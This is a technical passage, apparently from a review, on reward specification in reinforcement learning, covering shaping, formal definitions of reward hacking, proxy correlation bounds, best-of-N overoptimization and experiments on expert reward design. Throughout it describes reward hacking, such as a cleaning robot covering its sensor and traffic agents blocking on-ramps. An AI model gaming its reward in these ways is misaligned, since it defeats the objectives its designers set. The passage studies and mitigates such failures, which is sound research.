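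Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the potential-based remedy for such loops preserves the optimal policies. With Φ(s) as the potential of state s, each step earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take a run of two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, where s₂ ends the run and has a potential of 0. The return with shaping is

[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ − Φ(s₁)] = r₀ + γr₁ − Φ(s₀)

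The potential of the middle state cancels, leaving the original return minus Φ(s₀). Every route from s₀ loses the same amount, so the best route does not change.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and Φ(s₀) be 2. One route goes through state A, which has a potential of 5, and gives a reward of 1 on the second step. The other goes through B, which has a potential of 0, and gives a reward of 2 on the second step. Without shaping, the returns are 0.9 through A and 1.8 through B. With shaping, the rewards through A are 2.5 and −4, for a return of 2.5 − 3.6 = −1.1. The rewards through B are −2 and 2, for a return of −2 + 1.8 = −0.2. Shaping lowers both returns by 2, so B's return is still higher by 0.9.

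Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not just the best ones, so potential-based shaping passes the policy-ranking test from any given starting state. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus proved a similar result in 1975, and Ng and colleagues later added a partial converse, under which potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward with this guarantee. Designers can also change a reward without adding to it, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

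Shaping still affects learning because a learner does not know the total in advance. In the example, the first step toward A gives a reward of 2.5 and the first step toward B gives −2. The learner will initially prefer A, the worse route, until it has learned about the second step. A well-chosen potential makes learning easier. If Φ(s) equals the best return obtainable from s, the optimal action is the one with the highest immediate expected reward, so the learner doesn't need to look ahead.

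In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learning agents, each of which keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each state, and revises them with experience. One agent receives the shaping reward. The other does not, but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. Given the same experiences, the two make identical revisions. If they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as almost all such agents do, they also choose with the same probabilities.

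This helps the learner-free view considerably. A learner, as defined earlier, includes its starting weights, which for this kind of agent are its starting estimates. Adding a potential to the reward is therefore equivalent to changing the learner, so it makes sense to keep it separate from the task specification. However, Wiewiora proved this equivalence only for agents that store their estimates in a table, and Knox warns that people often overlook such assumptions when they apply shaping elsewhere.

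### Correct rewards that train at different speeds

The main objection to learner-free definitions is that they give little help in choosing a reward to train on. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman compared rewards that all passed the best-policy test. One of their worlds is a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The usual reward is −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. Sowerby and colleagues computed an alternative of −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1, which has the same optimal policy. Averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 steps, a Q-learning agent preferred the right action 83,666 times with the usual reward and 88,364 times with the alternative, a 29% drop in wrong preferences.

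The difference can be much larger. Sowerby and colleagues also used a row of 60 states with the goal at the far end, and compared a reward of 1 for reaching the goal with a reward of −1 for every step until the agent arrives. Going straight to the goal is optimal under both. Earlier theoretical work had found that when an agent's estimates start at 0, the time it needs under the goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states, because it has no guidance until it reaches the goal by accident. Under the step penalty, the time grows only with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, because the agent avoids what it has already tried. In the experiment, too, the agent learned faster under the step penalty.

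More frequent rewards did not always speed up learning. When Sowerby and colleagues put the same small bonus at every third state along the row, the agent learned more slowly than with only a step penalty and a goal reward. It learned faster when the bonuses rose toward the goal.

A stricter definition would not resolve this objection. With the experiment's γ of 0.95, an agent that reaches the goal on step k has a return of 0.95ᵏ⁻¹ under the goal reward and 19 × 0.95ᵏ⁻¹ − 20 under the step penalty. The second return is a positive multiple of the first plus a constant, so the two rewards rank all trajectories, and all lotteries over them, the same way. They therefore specify the same task by the strictest test available, yet an agent may learn quickly from one and hardly at all from the other.

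Defenders answer that usefulness for training is a separate property from correctness, as it is in Sowerby and colleagues' own definitions. Wiewiora's result supports this in the 60-state example. The step penalty is the same as a goal reward of 19 with a potential of 20 in every state except the goal. After rescaling, an agent that learns from the original goal reward but starts with estimates of about 1.05 instead of 0 will make the same choices as the agent with the step penalty, provided it only compares which estimate is highest. So changing only the starting estimates could produce the whole difference in speed.

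Some features that affect learning speed can also be calculated without training an agent. One is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A larger gap should make the best action easier to identify, and the gap is about 0.0024 for the goal reward and 0.0485 for the step penalty. The action gap is an imperfect guide, because multiplying the goal reward by 20 would make the two gaps about equal without changing what an agent with initial estimates of 0 does. Sowerby and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting rewards to between −1 and 1.

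Separating the two properties works less well for the worm-eating bird. The designer's reward function passes every test, but the bird does worse with it than by moving at random. The best reward function that Sorg and colleagues found mainly rewards exploration, so it fails the lottery test. A defender of this view can recommend a bird with a better memory. If that is not possible, the bird has to train on a reward function that is incorrect under the definition, and the correct one is used to evaluate its behavior.

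Knox accepts this arrangement in general. He recommends writing an aligned reward function first, adding any shaping as a separate function, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return stalls or falls, the designer can see that the shaping has begun to change the task.

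## The view that a reward is adequate up to a given amount of optimization

A middle position between the other two views is to judge R adequate up to a certain amount of optimization and inadequate beyond it. For example, if the two returns on Knox's plot diverge halfway through a training run, the reward was useful until then. The amount of optimization can be specified as a set of policies that optimization can reach, or as a distance from a policy that the designer already trusts. Neither method requires naming an algorithm or a network, so one verdict can cover many learners.

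### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call R and U hackable relative to a policy set Π and an environment if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_R(π) < J_R(π′) and J_U(π) > J_U(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the reward and lowers the designer's objective. If Π contains no such pair, R and U are unhackable on Π. This condition is more lenient than the policy-ranking test because it allows R to score two policies equally when U does not, or the other way round.

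Suppose Π for the cleaning robot contains only idle, tidy and tidy fast. These score 0, 6 and 9 under U and 0, 6 and 8 under R. U and R rank them in the same order, so R is unhackable on this set. This holds for any robot that can choose only among these three behaviors, whatever its algorithm. R becomes hackable if Π also includes the sensor trick, which scores 10 under R and 1 under U.

Removing policies from Π can never create a hackable pair. A designer with several learners in mind can therefore look for one set that contains every policy any of them could reach, without predicting which policy each will learn. Skalse and colleagues also make no assumption about the path an optimizer takes through Π. They consider this reasonable because deep reinforcement learning is erratic and poorly understood, so a designer can't count on an agent to find the best policy or rule out a sudden jump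 to a new one.

It is hard to tell by eye which simplifications of a reward are harmless. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. Suppose each room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the attic (worth 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). Rounding can cause the same problem. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3, that reward gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen.

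*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the definition to language models, where a policy gives a probability to each response to a prompt and J is the average score over prompts and responses. The definition still refers to a set of policies.

### Why randomizing breaks almost every reward

So far the cleaning robot has picked one behavior and kept to it. If it can also randomize, we can compare ordinary tidying with a mix of tidying fast 70% of the time and idling 30% of the time.

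| Policy | R | U |
|---|---|---|
| 70% tidy fast, 30% idle | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Tidy | 6 | 6 |

Ordinary tidying scores higher under R and the mixture scores higher under U, so R and U are hackable even without a sensor trick. As with W and the lottery test, the cause is the spacing of the scores. Going from tidy to tidy fast is worth 3 to the designer but only 2 under R.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. A reward is trivial on a set of policies Π if every policy in Π gets the same return, and two rewards are equivalent on Π if they rank its policies in the same order. Their first theorem applies when Π contains an open set, which means roughly that Π includes some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Two nontrivial rewards are then unhackable on Π only if they are equivalent on it.

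This is because a policy's return depends linearly on its visit counts, the discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. Policies with the same return under R therefore lie on a flat sheet in the space of visit counts, and policies with the same return under U lie on another. If the sheets cross, moving from the crossing into one of the wedges between them raises R and lowers U. Any open set of policies includes part of such a wedge.

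The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, so if the policies are unrestricted, "unhackable" is equivalent to the policy-ranking test, except for trivial rewards. Requiring the policies to be good doesn't change this, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the highest R also contains an open set. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies.

Finite policy sets allow more unhackable rewards. For any U and any finite Π, Skalse and colleagues state that some nontrivial reward is unhackable with U without being equivalent to it. They start from U and gradually change it into a reward that reverses the order of two policies. Just before the order reverses, the two policies must tie, and the reward that ties them is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie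 on one line. Idle, tidy and an even mixture of the two fail this condition. Every reward scores the mixture exactly halfway between idle and tidy, so it ranks the three as U does, ranks them in reverse or gives them all the same score.

Some imperfect rewards are worse than others, but the definition counts the mixture example, which lowers U by 0.3, in the same way as the sensor trick, which lowers it by 8. Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is arguably too strict and suggest ignoring reversals in which U falls by less than some ε. For the robot, this gives the designer the distinction they need. Across all mixtures of idle, tidy and tidy fast, switching to a policy with a higher R never lowers U by more than 0.75. With ε set to 1, R is therefore acceptable without the sensor trick and unacceptable with it.

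Another problem they raise is that the definition treats R and U symmetrically. It counts a policy with low R and high U against the reward even if no learner would find that policy. For example, an agent that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Hackability is therefore far from a guarantee that hacking will happen.

### The angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the angle between two rewards to predict when optimization turns harmful. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) The paper treats each reward as a vector, removes any part that cannot affect a comparison between policies, and measures the angle between the resulting vectors. The angle is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

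For the cleaning robot, the part to remove is the average of the four scores. Removing it leaves −6, 0, 2 and 4 for R and −4, 2, 5 and −3 for U, in the order idle, tidy, tidy fast and cover. The cosine of the angle between R and U is then 22/√(56 × 54), or about 0.40, so the angle is about 66°. Without the sensor trick, the same calculation gives about 5°.

The possible visit counts fill a flat-sided solid with a deterministic policy at every corner. Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, which moves in the direction that raises R fastest until it meets a side of the solid, then slides along that side. If the angle between R and U is under 90° and training starts inside the solid, U rises at first. Each time the path meets a side, it turns, and the new direction may lower U.

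The whole process can be worked out for a robot that starts by choosing each of the four behaviors a quarter of the time.

| Point on the path | Idle | Tidy | Tidy fast | Cover sensor | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| First turn | 0% | 25% | 33% | 42% | 8.33 | 4.92 |
| Second turn | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 9.33 | 3.67 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.00 | 1.00 |

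Up to the first turn, the robot raises R mostly by idling less, and idling has the lowest score under both R and U. After that, the robot no longer idles, so further gains in R come from replacing tidying with the sensor trick.

The gain in R per unit of distance falls from 7.48 on the first stretch to 2.83 on the second and 1.41 on the third. Karwowski and colleagues use this decline to decide when to stop. If the designer knows only that the angle between R and U is at most θ, training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

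(J_R(πᵢ₊₁) − J_R(πᵢ)) / distance(πᵢ, πᵢ₊₁) < sin θ · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the adjusted reward vector and the distance is between visit counts. Below this threshold, at least one objective within angle θ of R would get worse. With θ at 66°, the robot's threshold is 6.86, so training stops at the first turn, where U is at its highest on this path. If the robot cannot cover its sensor, the angle is 5° and the threshold is only 0.53. Training then continues until the robot always tidies fast, for a U of 9.

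The rule holds for any optimizer whose gains diminish in this way, and it selects the policy with the best worst case among those on the optimizer's path. Karwowski and colleagues tested it on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They blended random pairs of rewards to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but because it is cautious, it gave up on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

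The 19.3% figure is not an estimate of how often engineers' rewards fail, because nobody wrote these rewards for a purpose. The designer also has to supply the angle θ, which requires some knowledge of U. If the true angle is larger than the designer's value, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Distance from a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost no realistic reward is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. They argue that a designer usually has some typical behavior in mind and picks a reward that tracks the objective over that behavior. They represent it by a base policy and give two definitions:

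- R is an r-correlated proxy if R and U have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for R has a lower U than the base policy. R is hackable if one of its optimal policies does this.

The base policy is the standard for both what counts as a reasonable proxy and what counts as failure. A reward of −U is not a proxy, so the damage from optimizing it does not count as reward hacking. A mediocre result does not count either if it beats the base policy.

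One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence many human drivers. U is the negative of total commuting time, and R is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The optimized cars block the highway's on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic fast but leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

A reward can correlate highly with U under the base policy and still be unsafe to maximize. Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy idles 25% of the time, tidies 50%, tidies fast 24% and covers the sensor 1%. Its average U is 5.17, and R has a correlation of 0.95 with U. R is still hackable, because maximizing it means covering the sensor. S has a correlation of only 0.66 with U but is not hackable, because maximizing it means tidying fast.

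It does make R safe to pursue for some distance. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(J_U(π) − J_U(base)) / σ_U ≥ (1/r) · [(J_R(π) − J_R(base)) / σ_R − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here σ_U and σ_R are the standard deviations of U and R under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visit frequencies differ from the base policy's. It equals the new policy's visit frequency divided by the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

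A robot that always tidies fast has a χ² of 1/0.24 − 1, or about 3.2, and one that always covers the sensor has a χ² of 1/0.01 − 1, or 99. The formula guarantees a U of at least 6.67 for the first robot, which actually scores 9. It guarantees only 0.27 for the second, which scores 1. The designer can therefore tell in advance that switching to tidying fast will improve on the base policy, but the formula gives no such assurance about covering the sensor. The guarantee is the same whichever algorithm produced the policy.

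*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) works out the worst objective compatible with a given correlation. Its bound is slightly tighter, at 6.74 for tidying fast. It also points out that the correlation does not constrain states and actions that the base policy never visits. If the robot's base policy never covered the sensor, changing the reward for covering it would not change r.

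Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea by training on R minus a penalty for distance from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. They trained the chatbot with a reward model based on human preferences and used a larger reward model in place of U.

| Environment | Base policy | R, no penalty | R, χ² penalty | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
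| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

Every reward led to hacking without the penalty and to an improvement with it. However, these results use whichever penalty strength scored best on the true reward, U, among those the experimenters tried. A designer who cannot measure U would have to choose the strength some other way, so the table shows that a good limit existed in each case, but not how easily a designer could have found it.

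The measure of distance from the base policy also matters. For insulin dosing, training with a penalty on changes in the controller's choice of dose in each state did no better than the base policy. Slightly smaller doses add up over time and take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in which states the patient reaches avoids this.

Engineers who train language models usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio. Making a rare output more common raises the KL divergence much less than it raises χ². Suppose the base model produces a kind of nonsense once in a million responses, and the trained model produces it once in a hundred. The KL divergence is about 0.08, while χ² is about 100. If the reward model mistakenly gives this nonsense a score of 10,000, average reward rises by about 100 and U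 hardly changes.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without being any more useful than the base model. Errors are heavy-tailed when their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can raise usefulness without limit. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which may be why the KL penalty has worked in practice. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the KL penalty also did almost as well as the χ² penalty, scoring 16.81.

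Staying close to a base policy is less attractive when that policy is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a weak reference policy only for comparison. The researchers train a policy on the current reward, ask people to compare its behavior with the reference policy's, and correct the reward, mainly by lowering it where the optimized policy did something people disliked. Then they train again. Each round extends the range over which the reward is reliable, and they find that correcting a few transitions may be enough.

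### Small test error and large regret

Engineers often check a learned reward model on examples left out of its training. A low average error on those examples is weak evidence of what will happen when a learner searches for high scores. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem for language models. They measure a reward model's quality by its mean squared error ε² on responses from a base model, and they define regret as how much lower U is than it would be under some better comparison policy.

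The link between error and regret depends on coverage. The coverage number C is the average, over the comparison policy's responses, of how many times more likely that policy is than the base model to produce them. A large C means that the base model rarely produces the good responses. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a case with

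regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.0001, regret can be at least 0.025 when C is 100 and at least 0.25 when C is 10,000. The reward model's test error is the same in both cases.

The cleaning robot is a simple example of the mismatch. R scores the sensor trick 9 points too high, which adds 81 times the trick's frequency to the mean squared error. If the base policy covers the sensor once in 10,000 times, the trick adds only 0.0081. Yet a learner that maximizes R gets a U of 1 instead of 9.

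Huang and colleagues then look at best-of-N sampling, in which the base model produces N responses and the reward model picks its favorite. N is a direct measure of optimization. Up to constant factors, they bound the regret by

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

where R_max is the highest possible reward. Drawing more responses shrinks the part of the bound that is divided by N, because a good response is more likely to be among them. It enlarges the square root, because the draws also include more of the rare responses that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases regret really does grow with √N, so the increase isn't just an artifact of a loose bound.

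Best-of-N is easy to calculate for the cleaning robot with the base policy above (25% idle, 50% tidy, 24% tidy fast, 1% cover). When draws tie for the highest reward, the robot picks one at random.

| Number of draws | Average U, selecting by R | Average U, selecting by S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| 5 | 7.89 | 7.72 |
| 9 | 8.08 | 8.57 |
| 100 | 3.93 | 9.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

R is the better reward when the robot compares two to five draws, and S is better from six onward, though nothing else about the robot has changed. Selecting by R improves on the base policy for up to 64 draws and does worse than the base policy from 65 on, so the designer could fairly call R adequate up to N = 64.

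That number depends on the base policy as well as on R. If the base policy covered the sensor once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, and tidied fast a little more often to make up the difference, R would remain useful up to about 6,300 draws. For a language model, the base policy comes from the starting weights, which are part of the learner. Someone who holds the middle position therefore doesn't have to name the algorithm, but still has to name the base policy.

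More computing power doesn't always mean more optimization. Huang and colleagues propose a selection method with one setting for the number of samples and another for how far the choice may depart from the base model. They prove that when the second setting is fixed, performance never drops below a certain level, however many samples the method draws. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports that a softer version of best-of-N, which selects partly by chance, can reduce overoptimization when the reward model is weak. The training budget alone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a learner optimizes its reward.

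### What learners can and cannot share

A claim that a reward is adequate can also be limited to learners that come close to the best policy for that reward, instead of those that stay near a starting point. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) study a leader who adds rewards to an environment to influence a follower. In their main application, the leader places decoys to defend a computer network against the follower, an attacker. The standard solution can fail if the follower breaks ties in an unexpected way or is slightly irrational. Wu and colleagues compute rewards that still work for any follower whose choices are close enough to optimal, and for two models in which worse choices are less likely but still possible. Such a reward exists whenever the leader can get the best possible result without spending the whole budget. One reward can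 therefore suit a class of learners, provided the designer knows roughly how far they fall short of the optimum.

Unhackability rules out exploitation, but it does not ensure that a learner will learn anything from the reward. S is unhackable on the robot's four pure behaviors because it never reverses U's order on them, yet the weak robot fails to train on it. A reward of 0 for everything is unhackable on every set of policies, but no robot learns anything from it.

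Restricting Π to the policies that the weak robot could reach doesn't solve this. Under R, the robot can get from idle to tidy quickly, so all three harmless behaviors belong in the set, and S is unhackable on that set too. The robot is limited by the way it searches, which Π does not describe.

The definition also does not cover the failure of Sorg and colleagues' worm-eating bird. When the bird had the designer's reward, R and U were identical and therefore unhackable on every set of policies, but the bird's model of the world was faulty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse and colleagues' definition to faulty world models. A model is exploitable if two policies rank in opposite orders under the model and in the real environment. Some of the results carry over, including the near-impossibility of avoiding reversals on large policy sets, but the guarantee for finite sets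 does not. For a designer who tolerates reversals smaller than some ε, the paper derives a planning horizon within which no larger ones can occur. If an agent plans with a learned model, the designer therefore needs to limit how far ahead it plans as well as how hard it pursues R.

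## Does changing only the algorithm or its settings change the verdict?

Changing only the algorithm or its settings can reverse the verdict on a reward, at least in small worlds. Most of the direct evidence comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). They kept the designer's objective fixed, trained different learners on the same rewards and compared the resulting rankings.

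### Hungry Thirsty

Their environment, adapted from earlier work by Singh, Lewis and Barto, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry on every step except those that follow a successful meal. On each step it also has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it must go back to the water. U is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

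Every reward in the study consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

U itself is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer who wants to encourage drinking can make b higher than a, so that the agent benefits from reaching the water before it has eaten.

Booth and colleagues use the term "learning context" for an algorithm, its settings and an environment taken together. They say that a reward R₁ is overfit to a set of contexts D₁, drawn from a wider distribution D, if there is another reward R₂ such that

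E_{d ~ D₁}[U(R₁, d)] > E_{d ~ D₁}[U(R₂, d)]

E_{d ~ D}[U(R₁, d)] < E_{d ~ D}[U(R₂, d)]

where U(R, d) is the score of a policy trained on R in context d. R₁ does better than R₂ in the contexts where the designer tried it and worse over the whole range.

Which reward is overfit depends on D. If D contains the weak and strong cleaning robots in equal numbers, R averages (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and S averages (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5, so S is overfit to the strong robot. If D has three strong robots for every weak one, R averages 3 and S averages 6.75, so R is overfit to the weak robot. Overfitting is also different from misspecification. Even a reward identical to U can be overfit, because the definition compares rewards only through training.

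### How learners ranked the rewards

Booth and colleagues tested Q-learning with 5,196 rewards, which they built from nine values between −1 and 1 after discarding some that obviously favored drinking over eating. They trained ten agents on each for 2,000 episodes and varied either the discount factor γ or the learning rate α, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates.

They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that train neural networks. DDQN is a version of Q-learning, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. All three take much longer to run, so this comparison covered only 107 rewards, all written by human experts, with ten agents per reward and 5,000 episodes per agent.

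The table gives the Kendall correlation between rankings, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders.

| Rewards | Learners compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
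| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

These correlations are very low. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two learners agree 56% of the time about which of two rewards is better, compared with 50% by chance. Even at the highest correlation, 0.25, they agree only about 62% of the time.

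Some rewards ranked very differently under different algorithms. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], the DDQN agent averaged 232,055 hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes, while the A2C agent averaged 107. That is about 46 of the 200 steps in each episode for DDQN, and about one step every 47 episodes for A2C.

Booth and colleagues ran this comparison 30 more times and reported 90% intervals of 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C. (The score can't be negative, but the method used to compute the intervals doesn't account for that.) The difference is real, but with the intervals centered at about 139,000 and 15,000, it is only about half as large as it first looked. The intervals are also too narrow. Their width implies that single-run scores span no more than about 225,000, yet the first ten DDQN runs averaged more than that.

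One should expect a smaller gap after picking the most extreme of 107 rewards based on ten noisy runs. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, saw a similar drop when searching for rewards for PPO agents. The three best rewards from an evolutionary search all did worse on fresh runs, and the top score fell from 0.707 to 0.587. The three best from a purely random search did slightly better on fresh runs, so the effect isn't universal.

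Noise also affects the correlations. Even two rankings from the same learner, each based on ten new runs, would not agree perfectly. The correlations in the table are all between different learners, so they don't show how much of the disagreement is due to noise. Changing the learner probably has a somewhat smaller effect than they suggest.

### Whether misspecified rewards explain the disagreement

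Faulty rewards cannot account for all of the disagreement between learners. For the 107 expert rewards, Booth and colleagues included only those whose best policy scored as well as the true metric's best policy when food and water were in adjacent corners. This partly rules out the explanation that many of the rewards were simply wrong and only some learners exposed the faults, which someone who thinks misspecification doesn't depend on the learner could offer.

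The check covered only the easy layouts, though, and the reward on which DDQN and A2C differed looks faulty in the hardest ones. It gives 0.2 for being hungry but not thirsty. On the 6 × 6 grid, food and water can be 16 steps apart. At that distance, by a rough calculation, an agent that stays beside the water averages about 0.17 per step, while one that sets out for food averages about 0.13 because it usually becomes thirsty on the way and has to turn back. When the food is 5 steps away, setting out for it averages about 0.40. In the hardest layouts, an agent that never eats may therefore be maximizing its reward. This can't fully explain A2C's result, because ten random layouts would almost certainly include some easy ones, and A2C hardly ate at all.

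A cleaner case comes from the Q-learning experiments, where 1,000 runs with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gave an interval of 4,965 to 20,234 for γ = 0.99 and 86,653 to 101,922 for γ = 0.8. The center of the second interval is more than seven times that of the first.

This reward ranks every policy exactly as U does. After a successful meal, the agent is thirsty 10% of the time whatever its policy. If a and b are equal, the expected reward on a step is therefore

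a + (0.1c + 0.9d − a) · P(not hungry)

For [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], this comes to −1 + 0.99 · P(not hungry). Episodes have a fixed length, so the −1 is the same for every policy, and the reward passes the policy-ranking test in every layout. The rewards that scored best with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0, 1], also pass in every layout. A designer could not learn which reward to use with which learner by comparing these rewards with U.

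Changing the discount factor hardly changes the goal here, since the best plan at either value is to go to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise. A more likely explanation is how far the agent's estimates have to fall before they become useful. An agent that keeps getting about −1 per step should expect a total of −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 for γ = 0.8 and −100 for γ = 0.99. If its estimates start near 0, they have much further to fall in the second case.

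This also shows a weakness in how Booth and colleagues score learners. They add up U over all of training, so a reward that leads slowly to an excellent policy can score worse than one that leads quickly to a mediocre policy. Some of the reversals might disappear if only the final policies counted. A2C's score of 107 is harder to explain this way, since the agent had apparently learned nothing useful after 5,000 episodes.

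The best of the 107 rewards, however, was the same for PPO and A2C. It was [0, 0, 1, 1], the true metric itself, so a designer using either algorithm would have done best to leave the reward alone. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that all of these results come from one small domain, which has no reward for location and so little room for shaping.

### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them PhD students, to spend up to an hour on the same task. The participants chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and tried about four rewards on average. All but one shaped the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the true metric.

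The researchers checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy from the rules of the environment. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 were, so 53% failed to encode the task in at least one layout. One participant submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], which makes drinking forever the best policy. Most participants chose each number by how good that state seemed, without working out how the rewards would add up over an episode.

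That result supports the learner-free view. These rewards fail the best-policy test, and value iteration revealed the failure without any of the learners the participants had chosen.

The evidence that experts overfit their rewards is weaker. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. They trained standard versions of A2C, DDQN and PPO on every reward each participant had tried, and counted a participant as overfitting if a rejected reward scored over 20,000 more than the submitted one with any of the three algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 met this condition. One of them had rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

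However, this test leaves out half of the definition. Booth and colleagues did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so they did not establish that the submitted reward was better in the context where its designer had tried it. Some participants may have picked the wrong reward. The threshold of 20,000 is also low, since it equals only four steps per episode. The DDQN average for [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] fell by about 93,000 between the first ten runs and the next 30. With several rewards and three algorithms per participant, noise alone could produce some of the fifteen cases.

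### How far ahead to plan depends on the data

The training budget can change the verdict even when the reward is exactly right. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes, as Knox does, between the problem's discount factor, called the evaluation discount (γ_eval), and the agent's own, γ. The agent plans with γ and a model it has estimated from n samples of each action in each state.

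If the model were perfect, planning with γ_eval would be best. With an estimated model, a farsighted agent can overfit, because it relies on long chains of predictions that contain errors. When the reward function is known, Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) · R_max + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √(log(2|S||A||Π_γ| / δ) / 2n)

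Here R_max is the highest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Π_γ is the set of policies that are optimal at γ for some version of the environment's dynamics. The first term is the loss from shortsightedness, which falls as γ rises toward γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and falls with more data.

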